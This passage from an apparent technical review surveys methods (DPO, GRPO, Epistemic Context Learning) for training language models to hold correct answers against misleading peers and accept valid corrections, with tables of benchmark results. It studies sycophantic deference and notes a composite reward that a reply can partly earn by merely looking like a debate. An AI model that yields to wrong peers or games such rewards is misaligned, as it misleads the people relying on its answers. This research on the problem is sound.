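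PBT improved both resistance and acceptance in the Llama models, but in Mistral-7B acceptance fell from 65.6% to 59.2%. This 6.4-point drop is close to the standard deviation across the PBT runs (6.3 points), so three runs are too few to tell whether it is real. Even if it is, it is much smaller than the model's 27.7-point gain in resistance.

The 50% line depends on the test's even split between right and wrong starting answers. Llama-3.1-70B answers 73% of trivia questions correctly on its own. Suppose a peer opposed it on every question, arguing for a wrong answer whenever the model was right and for the correct answer whenever it was wrong. The formula for accuracy after discussion, pR + (1 − p)U, then gives 56% for the untrained model and 77% for the PBT version. A model that never changed its answers would score 73%, so most of the improvement over the untrained model could come from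 simply never changing answers. PBT's better discrimination between right and wrong arguments adds about 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B would score 61% after PBT, about what the untrained 8B model scored before any discussion, because the training lowered its initial accuracy.

This is only a rough conversion, partly because the models did not write the answers they were defending. The test dialogues come from the same pipeline as the training data, so the 70B model starts from an answer that a smaller model wrote and may abandon it more readily than its own. The researchers also capped most replies at 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured trade-off between holding and correcting answers depends on how much a model may say before it answers, so the same models might behave differently if they could reason at greater length.

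### Safety questions and knowledge questions

DuET-PD tests the same idea with persistent scripted peers. Tan and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: untrained, untrained with a cautionary prompt, trained only on Resist pairs (Resist DPO), and trained on both Resist and Relent pairs (Holistic DPO). The figures below are percentages after three turns of persuasion. The last column averages resistance and acceptance with equal weight, so a model that always holds its position or always yields scores 50.

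| Questions | Version | Correct at first | Acceptance | Harmful flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Untrained | 72.0 | 71.7 | 94.2 | 38.7 |
| | Cautionary prompt | 72.0 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 53.1 |
| | Resist DPO | 90.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 50.3 |
| | Holistic DPO | 89.0 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 78.2 |
| Knowledge | Untrained | 37.4 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 51.0 |
| | Cautionary prompt | 37.4 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 51.9 |
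| | Resist DPO | 36.5 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 53.9 |
| | Holistic DPO | 37.5 | 89.4 | 73.5 | 58.0 |

After Resist DPO, the model almost never changed its answers to safety questions. It abandoned 0.7% of its correct answers and accepted 1.2% of corrections. On the same questions, Holistic DPO cut harmful flips from 94.2% to 14.0% and kept acceptance of corrections at 70.3%, close to its starting level. Holistic DPO worked far less well on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned 73.5% of its correct answers and its average was only 7 points above the untrained model's.

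Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the same questions without any extra training. On safety questions it resisted well but accepted only 26.3% of corrections, for an average of 56.9, so the much smaller Llama model scored higher after Holistic DPO. On knowledge questions GPT-4o averaged 67.1 and still scored higher than the Llama model.

The cautionary prompt told the model to consider all the evidence, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be incorrect. It had almost no effect on knowledge questions. On safety questions it improved both rates, and acceptance reached 87.3%, higher than after Holistic DPO. But the model still gave up four out of five correct answers, so an instruction alone could not replace training.

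The acceptance rates for safety questions cover different sets of questions. The untrained model got 132 of the 472 test questions wrong, while the model trained with Holistic DPO got 52 wrong, so its 70.3% acceptance rate covers a smaller and perhaps harder set.

On the safety questions, the Resist DPO model would have ranked above the Holistic DPO model on final accuracy alone. If every correct answer meets a misleading peer and every wrong one meets a corrective peer, Resist DPO finishes with 89.6% of these questions right and Holistic DPO with 84.3%. At a starting accuracy of 90%, resistance counts nine times as much as acceptance because there are nine correct answers to keep for every wrong one to fix. On the knowledge questions, Holistic DPO scores higher, with 65.8% against 43.2% for Resist DPO. The untrained model, which nearly always yields, scores 63.1% on them because most of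 its initial answers are wrong and the peers correct them.

### How the amount of data changes the comparison

Tan and colleagues also trained the model on smaller portions of each dataset. These runs weaken the case for Holistic DPO on knowledge questions.

| Training | Preference pairs | Knowledge: resistance | Knowledge: acceptance | Safety: resistance | Safety: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
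| Resist, 20% | 5,404 | 27.9 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| Resist, 40% | 10,764 | 75.8 | 50.2 | 98.0 | 10.4 |
| Resist, 100% | 25,610 | 93.4 | 14.4 | 99.3 | 1.2 |
| Holistic, 20% | 10,234 | 15.7 | 96.5 | 75.4 | 86.4 |
| Holistic, 40% | 20,382 | 20.0 | 94.2 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| Holistic, 100% | 48,332 | 26.5 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

The model did slightly better on both knowledge rates with a fifth of the Resist data than with the full Holistic set, which has nine times as many pairs. With two fifths of the Resist data, its average was 63.0, higher than in any Holistic run. On safety questions, the full Holistic set did slightly better than the smallest Resist set. Resistance was nearly equal, and acceptance was 70.3% compared with 64.8%.

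The published comparison is between a fully trained one-sided model and a fully trained balanced one, and much of the difference between them comes from how far training has moved each one from its starting point. The Relent pairs clearly make the model grow stubborn more slowly. It is much less clear whether they also teach it to judge its peers better, at least on knowledge questions. The researchers don't report how much results vary between runs, so gaps of a few points may be noise.

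Balanced data still has a practical advantage. One-sided training works well only within a narrow range of data amounts. When the share of Resist data used rose from 20% to 40%, acceptance on safety questions fell from 64.8% to 10.4%. To stop at the right point, a developer would have to measure both acceptance and resistance throughout training. With Holistic DPO, acceptance on the same questions never fell below 70%. The smallest Holistic set gave the highest average on safety questions, 80.9, and larger sets mainly raised resistance while lowering acceptance. Tan and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of balanced data may be enough.

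### Why balance came more easily on safety questions

The measurements alone rule out some explanations. The untrained model gave in to misleading peers almost equally often in both domains, so it did not start with firmer positions on safety. It could also be trained to resist peer pressure on knowledge questions, since Resist DPO cut harmful flips there to 6.6%. After Holistic DPO, the model could both resist and yield, but on knowledge questions it was poor at telling which to do.

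Training also raised the model's initial accuracy on safety questions from 72% to about 90%, while accuracy on knowledge questions hardly changed. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that training on persuasive dialogues can improve safety more generally, but they did not test how. One possibility is that safe options look alike. They kept only safety questions with exactly one safe option, and in one example, about self-induced abortion, two options describe dangerous methods and the other begins "Do not attempt". A model that has learned to look for the harmless option will answer more accurately on its own, reject a peer who argues for a harmful option and accept a peer who argues for the safe one. Right answers to questions about physics or law don't share a feature like this.

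The model may also have learned the topic shortcut, holding firm on safety questions and giving way on knowledge questions. But that shortcut alone would give an average of 50 in each domain, and the safety average was 78.2.

Ignorance is another possible explanation, and an earlier experiment offers some support for it. Wei and colleagues reasoned that a model cannot learn to separate truth from a user's opinion on claims whose truth it does not know, so they removed the claims that each model got wrong when no opinion was present. Their 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM rejected the false sums almost perfectly with this filter but behaved erratically without it. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 37% of DuET-PD's knowledge questions correctly, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. On questions it had only guessed, the Resist pairs rewarded it for defending an answer without grounds.

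The PBT results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. After training, the three models ranked in the order of their initial trivia accuracy, but the best was also by far the largest and had already led before training. A more direct test would repeat Holistic DPO using only knowledge questions that the model answers correctly several times in a row. If ignorance is the obstacle, harmful flips on these questions should drop much closer to the safety figure.

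### When mixed data teaches the wrong distinction

Training a model on examples of both holding firm and giving way does not produce balance if the model can tell them apart by something other than who is right. Yang and Yeung (2026) showed this in *Resist, Update, Reject*, using DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their task, the model weighs a few clues and chooses one of two answers, and then a source asserts the other one. The training pairs rewarded holding firm against pressure alone and switching when a source gave testimony. No label depended on whether the testimony was reliable.

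The researchers varied the weight on the switching pairs and then added a case missing from training, a source that admits to being right only half the time. This is no more informative than a coin toss, so the model should keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| Weight on switching pairs | Held against bare pressure | Switched for a reliable source | Held against a coin-toss source |
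|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 0 | 85 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 25 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 83 | 3 |
| 2 | 31 | 97 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16 | 67 | 52 |

As the model came to accept reliable testimony, it also accepted more worthless testimony. The last two columns average 60% for the untrained model and at most 54% for any trained model, so the training removed some of the judgement the model already had. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar link in untrained models, where less sycophantic models also tend to update less when they have good reason to.

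PBT and DuET-PD avoid this problem because their labels follow the correct answer. Yang and Yeung's remedy was to label the pairs by reliability. Let p be the probability of the model's answer given the clues, and r the source's stated probability of being right. The odds in favour of the model's answer start at p/(1 − p), and contrary testimony from the source divides them by r/(1 − r). The model should switch if the resulting odds are below 1, which happens exactly when r > p. A source with 75% reliability should therefore overturn an answer with a probability of 70% but not one with a probability of 80%.

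After DPO on pairs that followed this rule, the model made the right decision in 84% of test cases, averaged over three seeds, compared with 64% before training. With an instruction in the prompt instead of training, it reached 72%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies reached only 50%, while IPO, another method of training on preference pairs, reached 86%. In this task at least, training had to include the worse reply as well as the better one to improve the model's decisions. That may partly explain why Laban and colleagues, who used balanced data but trained the model only to imitate replies, solved the problem only partially.

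The trained model still tended to keep its answer, and typically changed it only when a source was about 10 points more reliable than the rule requires. After training on decimals, it was 81% accurate with percentages, but only 43% accurate when a source described itself as correct on "about 3 of 4 comparable cases". Peers in a debate seldom state their reliability as a number, and a peer that did could be wrong about it.

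## Reinforcement learning with peers' answers in the prompt

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward needs only the correct answer to each question. The developer puts the question and the peers' answers into the prompt, and the model reasons in its own words and is rewarded only if its final answer is correct. The data doesn't label whether the model should hold firm or give way in each dialogue. By contrast, Yang and Yeung's rule needs a source that states how reliable it is, and preference training needs someone to decide which of two replies is better.

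### How one reward can favour both holding and yielding

Suppose a model would answer a question correctly on its own, but its peers all give the same wrong answer. If some but not all of the replies GRPO samples keep the correct answer, those replies score above the group's average, and the update makes holding firm more likely on this prompt. If instead the peers are right and the model's own answer is wrong, the replies that switch to the peers' answer score above the average, and the update makes yielding more likely. The model can learn both behaviors only by responding to something that differs between the two prompts.

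How much it gains by doing so depends on the training questions. The table shows the reward for three ways of behaving.

| Who has the correct answer | Ignore the peers | Copy the peers | Pick the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and peers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the peers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let a be the share of questions on which only the model is right, and b the share on which only the peers are. Always ignoring the peers loses the reward on b, and always copying them loses it on a. Good judgement can therefore beat the better of these two rules by at most the smaller of a and b. If a is 30% and b is 5%, a model that always ignores the peers loses only 5 points of reward, so the developer still has to choose a balanced mix of peers, as with preference pairs.

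The bottom row, where neither side is right, matters too. There, a model can earn the reward only by working out an answer that nobody has given. If the training set contains no such questions, training never penalizes the habit of choosing among the answers already given.

### How KAIROS builds its peers

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of training methods in this setting. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz in which a model sees the answers of three to six other players before giving its own.

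The researchers first sample the model's answers to each question without peers to estimate its most likely answer and its confidence in that answer. They then write the peers' answers based on the distribution of these samples, so the opposition is tailored to each model. Peers either repeat the model's answer or contradict it, and the contradicting peers come in an "oppose-hard" and an "oppose-easy" version.

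Untrained Qwen2.5-14B corrected about 70% of its initial mistakes with oppose-easy peers, but only about 14% with oppose-hard ones. This is probably because oppose-easy peers have the correct answer in these cases, while oppose-hard peers usually have a different wrong one. If so, the "acceptance" measured with oppose-hard peers mostly shows how often the model finds the correct answer without help, rather than how readily it accepts correction.

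The prompt also contains four earlier rounds of the quiz, in which a peer agreed with the model anywhere from never to always. Song and colleagues call this past agreement "rapport". More rapport makes the model easier to sway. Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers against oppose-hard peers who had never agreed with it, and 54.0% against those who always had. Peers who agreed with the model in the past were not necessarily right, so its greater deference to them may be misplaced.

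The test has 3,000 questions from nine datasets, covering reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity. The 10,000 training examples come from other datasets in similar areas.

### What the researchers trained

Song and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, several versions of GRPO, and two prompts. One prompt, which they call empowering, tells the model to be confident and think for itself. The other tells it to reflect on its first answer and revise it. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct answer when shown the whole quiz with its peers.

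The GRPO versions differed in three ways. Some had the peers' answers in the training prompt and some had only the question. Some let the model reason freely, while others told it to stage a debate among inner voices with labels such as "Curious" and "Sceptical". The debate versions used a composite reward:

R = λ₁ · correct + λ₂ · format + λ₃ · voices

The λs are weights. The last term rewards a reply for containing such voices, having several distinct ones, and returning to an earlier voice after another has spoken. A reply can therefore earn part of the reward for looking like a debate, even if the debate doesn't help. Some runs used only questions on which the model had low confidence or a low rate of correct answers.

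The table below shows accuracy averaged across five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The averages are calculated from the published results for each dataset, with equal weight for each model and each of the four subject areas. All the GRPO runs in the table used the full set of questions.

| Version | Alone (%) | With peers (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.4 | 52.3 | −7.4% |
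| Empowering prompt | 60.3 | 53.4 | −11.4% |
| Reflective prompt | 56.4 | 49.0 | −13.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 45.1 | −16.6% |
| GRPO, question only, free reasoning | 66.8 | 56.6 | −15.2% |
| GRPO, peers in prompt, free reasoning | 65.6 | 60.8 | −7.3% |
| GRPO, peers in prompt, staged debate | 62.2 | 57.4 | −7.8% |

GRPO with peers' answers in the prompt and free reasoning gave the highest accuracy with peers. Training on questions alone made the models slightly more accurate by themselves, but their accuracy fell ten points when they saw peers' answers, compared with five for the models trained with peers. The staged debate lowered accuracy by more than three points both with and without peers.

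Some of the improvement may have little to do with peers. The benchmark's basic prompt asks only for an answer, while the GRPO prompt asks for reasoning first. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the empowering prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-3B's solo accuracy from 32.1% to 63.4%, close to the 64.9% it reached after GRPO with peers. When peers' answers were added, the prompted model fell to 34.2%, while the trained model fell only to 60.1%. The version trained on questions alone also scored 60.1%, so the model's resistance to peer pressure on these problems seems to come from learning to solve them, whether or not it trained with peers' answers.

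### Did training make the models less robust?

Song and colleagues measure robustness by the relative change in accuracy, which is accuracy with peers minus accuracy alone, divided by accuracy alone. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that GRPO with free reasoning performed best but reduced this relative robustness. According to the published abstract, carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and performance in smaller models. They also added larger models in the published version and found them much less susceptible to their peers. The empowering prompt almost eliminated the accuracy loss from peers in models above 32 billion parameters but increased it in smaller ones.

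The detailed results for the five trained models do not fit either description of GRPO very well. Average relative robustness hardly changed, from −7.4% to −7.3%. Relative robustness improved in Qwen2.5-7B (from −11.5% to −7.6%) and Qwen2.5-14B (from −9.2% to −6.4%) and stayed level in Llama-3.2-3B. It got worse in Llama-3.1-8B and especially in Qwen2.5-3B, which had gained slightly from its peers before training and lost 5.0% afterwards.

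The figures that the earlier version's summary lists for untrained Llama-3.1-8B appear to be those of the same model with the empowering prompt. With these figures, the average change is −7.7% for untrained models and −7.3% for the two GRPO versions with peers, a small improvement. With the correct figures, the untrained average is −6.6%, and GRPO looks slightly worse. (These averages weight the results differently from the table above.) The difference is too small to support a claim in either direction, since correcting one row changes its sign.

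The measure itself also works against a model that has become more accurate. Dividing the formula for accuracy after discussion by p gives the relative change:

(A' − p) / p = R − 1 + U · (1 − p) / p

As p rises, the last term shrinks. If a model corrects 30% of its mistakes and responds to peers exactly as before, raising its accuracy without peers from 56.4% to 65.6% moves the relative change from −7.4% to about −15%. The models trained with peers stayed at −7.3%, so their resistance, their acceptance or both must have improved. The models trained on questions alone ended at −15.2%, close to the −15% expected if their responses to peers had not changed.

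This fits the researchers' separate count of changed answers, in which GRPO left resistance within a percentage point of its starting level and improved acceptance. The gains were small in the hardest cases. Against oppose-hard peers, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's resistance from 54.0% to 57.7% and its rate of corrected mistakes from 13.9% to 16.7%. These results suggest that practice with peers stopped the models from losing more as they became more accurate, but the evidence that it gave them much better judgement is weak.

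### What supervised fine-tuning learned instead

Supervised fine-tuning used the same kind of quiz and did worst, although it did very well in the easiest situations. When its peers agreed with it, Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its correct answers after training, up from 81.0%. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 94.5% of corrections from oppose-easy peers, up from 44.1%. With oppose-hard peers, performance could fall below that of the untrained model.

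A model that always copied its peers would produce this pattern. It would keep every correct answer that its peers repeated, adopt every correction they offered, and fail whenever they were wrong. Across all conditions, fine-tuning raised acceptance by 6.6 points and lowered resistance by 16.3.

The difference may come from how the two methods use an answer. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct option given everything in the prompt, including the peers' answers, which often predict that option well, especially on questions the model cannot solve. Under GRPO, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reasoning that identifies a peer's mistake is reinforced along with the answer. This is only a partial safeguard against copying peers, because the model can also be rewarded for reasoning that leads to the answer most of them gave.

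The filtered GRPO runs show that this can happen. After training on all the questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.6% alone and 70.8% with peers. After training only on questions it seldom got right, it scored 72.5% alone and 50.7% with peers. Training on low-confidence questions gave 74.2% and 59.9%. A likely reason is that a model seldom has a correct answer to defend on questions it usually gets wrong. That makes a, the share of questions on which only the model is right, very small, so training rarely rewards holding firm. Developers often select difficult questions for reinforcement learning because easy ones produce groups in which every answer is correct, and the model learns nothing from those groups. With peers' answers in the prompt, selecting difficult questions may also train the model to defer.

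### What happens when both peers are wrong

Several of the same researchers later tested directly for copying in *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026). They used GRPO to train two 3-billion-parameter models with answers from two peers in the prompt. One peer was right in all five earlier rounds shown in the prompt and on the current question, while the other was always wrong. In one version the model saw only the peers' current answers, and in another it also saw their reasoning.

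After training, the researchers tested the model with two changes to the peers' answers. In the swapped test, the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the peer with the bad record gave the correct one. In the other, both peers were wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the same model trained without peers for comparison.

| Questions and model | Peers show | As in training | Records swapped | Both wrong | Trained without peers |
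|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | Answers | 73.0 | 62.2 | 5.4 | 64.9 |
| | Reasoning | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 | |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | Answers | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.5 | 37.8 |
| | Reasoning | 86.5 | 83.8 | 32.4 | |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | Answers | 75.7 | 67.6 | 12.2 | 63.5 |
| | Reasoning | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 | |
| Code, Llama-3.2-3B | Answers | 59.5 | 51.4 | 5.4 | 43.2 |
| | Reasoning | 83.8 | 85.1 | 20.3 | |

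When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply in every row, always below what the model achieved after training without peers. In the starkest case, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 73.0% to 5.4% on mathematics questions, although it could answer 64.9% of them after training without peers. If it had ignored the peers and solved the problem itself on even one question in six, it should have scored about 11%. Accuracy fell less when the model could see the peers' reasoning, perhaps because it could find a flaw in an argument or reuse a correct step.

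The test sets are small. Zhou and colleagues do not give the sizes in this part of the paper, but every mathematics percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 37, and every code percentage matches a whole number out of 74. The fall from 73.0% to 5.4% would then be from 27 correct answers to 2. Sampling error cannot explain that, since the 95% intervals are roughly 57% to 85% and 2% to 18%.

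It can explain much of what happened when the researchers swapped the records. The largest changes were four of the 37 mathematics questions and six of the 74 code questions, and accuracy rose in three of the eight rows. If the models had learned to trust the peer with the perfect record, accuracy should have fallen sharply. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mostly ignored the earlier rounds and judged the current answers. When Llama-3.2-3B saw only answers and one peer was right, its four scores were between 43% and 60%, about what it would get by picking a peer at random.

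### Copying as a lesson from the training mix

In this experiment, one of the two peers was right on every training question, so a model could earn full reward by choosing well between their answers and had no incentive to check whether both were wrong. Choosing is often easier than solving the problem, because a model that cannot derive a result may still recognize a wrong one, for instance by substituting it back into the equation. This strategy still worked in the swapped test, where one peer was right and accuracy changed little, but it failed in the test where both peers were wrong.

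The experiment doesn't show how much of the copying came from training. Zhou and colleagues report the tests with changed peers only for the trained models, so the untrained models might have collapsed as well. Untrained Qwen2.5-3B already showed signs of copying. It answered 66.2% of the code questions correctly by itself, but exactly 50.0% when it could see one right answer and one wrong one. Training raised the second figure to 75.7%, so the model got better at picking a peer, but it still depended on having a good peer to pick.

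Larger models that had not trained on this mix lost much less accuracy when all their peers were wrong. They were tested on 40 GPQA questions with four peers, of whom normally one was right and three defended wrong answers. When all four were wrong, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 77.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 87.5% to 72.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 77.5% to 57.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. These models could solve most of the questions themselves, so comparing them with the 3-billion-parameter models provides little evidence about the effect of training. The results do show that a model given four wrong answers need not adopt one of them.

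An outcome reward also taught smaller models much less when only one of four peers was right. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on prompts that showed four peers' answers and no earlier rounds. Across two datasets and two kinds of peer group, the change in accuracy ranged from −17.5 to +11.1 points and averaged about −1, whereas training with answers alone in the two-peer experiment had raised accuracy by 13 points on average. The number of wrong peers may explain the difference, since picking at random from four answers earns half as much reward as picking from two. But the models and questions also differ, some of these test sets contain only 40 questions, and a model that already does well alone has less to gain from learning to pick.

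The obvious remedy is to also train on questions that every peer gets wrong, which Zhou and colleagues recommend but did not test. KAIROS comes closer to doing this. When the model's own answer is wrong, supporting peers repeat it, and oppose-hard peers apparently do not give the correct answer either. This may be why GRPO on KAIROS did not produce a comparable collapse. However, no one has compared the same model trained on Zhou and colleagues' data and on KAIROS, and the KAIROS models were tested with the same kinds of peers they were trained with.

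Including the model's own independent solution in the prompt also helped. Zhou and colleagues tested this with their main method, Epistemic Context Learning, in which a model first assesses each peer's record. When all four peers were wrong and gave answers without reasoning, adding the model's own reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 45.0% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 35.0% to 55.0%. Both models still did far worse than when one peer was right.

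### Training the debaters together

In all these experiments, the peers' answers were fixed text and only one model learned. MAPoRL, a 2025 method by Park, Han and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train several debaters at once. Zhou and colleagues note that such methods typically assume all the debaters cooperate, so a debater gets no practice with a peer that tries to mislead it.

If two debaters are equally accurate, joint training would automatically remove any advantage from stubbornness or deference, because each debater is the only one to be right on the same share of questions, so a equals b. The value of good judgement then depends on how often the debaters make different mistakes. If two models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, exactly one of them will be right on 42% of questions. Judging those disagreements perfectly would score 21 points higher than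 always holding firm or always deferring. If the models always make the same mistakes, good judgement would gain nothing, and both would be wrong on 30% of questions instead of 9%.

Training two models on the same questions for the same reward could well push them toward the same mistakes. Their accuracy after debate might keep rising while they got less and less practice telling a right peer from a wrong one. To detect this, researchers would have to track how often the models disagree during training and test each with a partner that gives wrong answers.

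## Learning how far to trust a peer from its record

A model that cannot judge a peer's argument may still be able to find out how often that peer has been right. That record can matter because a persuasive argument may make a model less accurate than a bare answer would. On Zhou and colleagues' GPQA questions, where one peer was right and three were wrong, GPT-5-mini scored 82.5% alone, 87.5% when it saw the peers' answers, and 75.0% when the peers also argued for them.

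Models also overlook flaws that they can detect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which one source cited an impossibly precise statistic, a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. A normal interval would be about 3.5 points wide. The models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the discussion, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the statistic in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway. Listing the exact checks in the prompt did not solve the problem, because models that became much more suspicious of impossible figures also trusted valid ones less.

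Pradhan and Goley use Sperber and colleagues' 2010 distinction between vigilance about who is speaking and vigilance about what is said. Zhou and colleagues' main method, Epistemic Context Learning (ECL), trains the first kind.

### Two stages with different information

ECL gives the model a history of earlier questions, usually five, with every peer's answers. This history contains evidence of how often each peer was right, whereas the record in KAIROS shows how often a peer agreed with the model. In a published example, one earlier question is about the first day of spring in the United States. George correctly chooses 21 March, while Jack, Mary and Tony choose dates in April and May. George is also right in the other four rounds. The new question is what stays the same when a sound enters a denser medium, and George answers frequency.

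In stage one, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of the peers. In stage two, it sees this profile, the new question and the peers' current answers, and gives its own answer.

The example history does not mark which answers were correct, so under ECL the model has to judge the old answers itself instead of the new ones. This helps if the model can judge the answers to at least some of the earlier questions, but not if those questions are all as hard for it as the new one. The developer needs the correct answers to build the training data, though the model never sees them.

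Stage one leaves out the current answers because they would give the model a shortcut. In training, the peer with the perfect record is also right on the new question, so a model that saw the new answers could pick the most plausible one and name whoever gave it, without using the history. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded a single-stage model for naming the reliable peer, its final accuracy fell in all four comparisons. With answers alone, it dropped from 73.0% to 62.2% on mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% on code. They attribute the drop to this shortcut. That would explain why the extra reward didn't help, but it explains less clearly why the reward lowered accuracy.

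### Rewarding the profile or only the answer

ECL uses two rewards:

r_peer = 1 if the model names the most reliable peer, and 0 otherwise

r_outcome = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

In the explicit version, the model must name the most trustworthy peer. The peer-recognition reward trains stage one, and the outcome reward trains stage two. In the implicit version, the model writes a free-form summary of the peers' performance, and the outcome reward trains both stages.

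The outcome reward is a noisy training signal for stage one, because a good profile gets no reward if the model then makes a mistake in stage two, and a bad one gets full reward if the model solves the question unaided. Qwen3-8B answered 75.0% of GPQA questions correctly when it had named the right peer and 33.3% when it had not. At those accuracies, the average outcome reward for good and bad profiles would differ by 0.42, whereas the peer-recognition reward differs by 1.

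Zhou and colleagues compared the three versions on Qwen2.5-3B with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. All three had access to the history. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Questions | Peers show | Single stage | Implicit ECL | Explicit ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Answers | 73.0 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Maths | Reasoning | 86.5 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Code | Answers | 75.7 | 77.0 | 89.2 |
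| Code | Reasoning | 86.5 | 91.9 | 100.0 |

Splitting the task helped a little, and rewarding the profile helped more. If the test sets have 37 and 74 questions, as the percentages suggest, implicit ECL answered one to four more questions correctly than the single-stage version, and explicit ECL three to ten more. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could also get 100% by always copying the peer with the perfect record.

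### Results with four peers

The main experiments used 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, with four peers and five rounds of history. In the adversarial setting, one model wrote all the peers' arguments, arguing for the correct answer as one peer and for wrong answers as the other three. Only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B received reinforcement learning, while the larger models followed the two-stage prompts without training.

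The table shows results for the explicit version in the adversarial setting, with answers but no arguments. The last column covers a further test in which the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer to the new question. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with ECL | ECL, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
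| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 96.7 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 77.8 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 98.9 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8 | 84.4 | 97.8 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-4B | 52.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 62.5 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 90.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
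| | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 35.0 |

(The paper's main results give 67.5% instead of 62.5% for Qwen3-4B with ECL on GPQA.)

ECL improved accuracy in nine of the ten rows. The small models struggled to name the reliable peer on GPQA, where picking at random would succeed 25% of the time. This would be expected if they could not grade the earlier answers, and it limits the method where a weak model most needs help.

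Zhou and colleagues emphasize that ECL lets a 4-billion-parameter model outperform one with 30 billion parameters, but the larger model had no access to the history in these comparisons. With the explicit version of ECL, Qwen3-4B beat Qwen3-30B in five of eight comparisons, which covered both datasets, two kinds of peers, and answers with and without reasoning. On the adversarial MMLU-Pro questions with answers alone, it scored 82.2% against 75.6%. When the 30B model used the same two stages without training, it beat the trained 4B model in all eight comparisons. The main experiments also lack a version that reads the history and the new question together, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from having a record and how much from ECL's two stages.

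Training contributed less than the headline result suggests. Across the eight test conditions, reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of explicit ECL from 74.6% to 76.6% in Qwen3-4B and from 63.1% to 70.6% in Qwen3-8B. Before training, the 4B model scored 84.4% on adversarial MMLU-Pro with answers alone, slightly higher than after training.

In a more natural setting, Gemini 3 Flash was the strong peer beside three much weaker models. Most models still did better with ECL than without the history, but the gains were smaller. Gemini 3 Flash itself fell from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA with explicit ECL. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it had little to learn from a peer with the same knowledge. A peer's good record is therefore of limited use to a model that makes the same mistakes.

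### Fewer peers and shorter histories

Explicit ECL kept its advantage on MMLU-Pro, with reasoning visible, when Zhou and colleagues varied the number of peers and the number of earlier rounds. For Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, it beat the version without history by 3 to 14 points with two, three or four peers, and by 3 to 11 points with two, five or eight earlier rounds.

Two rounds are enough partly because the adversarial records are clear. One peer is always right and the others are always wrong, so the model can tell whom to trust from a single earlier question that it can grade. Ordinary peers would be harder to rank. If one peer is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent, the better peer will be ahead after five rounds only 64% of the time. They will tie 21% of the time, and the worse peer will be ahead 14% of the time.

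The explicit version also covers only which peer is most trustworthy, not how trustworthy that peer is. The best member of a poor group may still be less reliable than the model. Even five correct answers out of five are limited evidence. If every level of accuracy were equally likely beforehand, a peer with that record would have an expected accuracy of 6/7, or about 86%. Under Yang and Yeung's rule for two-option questions, that peer's answer should not overturn an answer the model has good reason to hold with 90% confidence.

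### When the trusted peer is wrong

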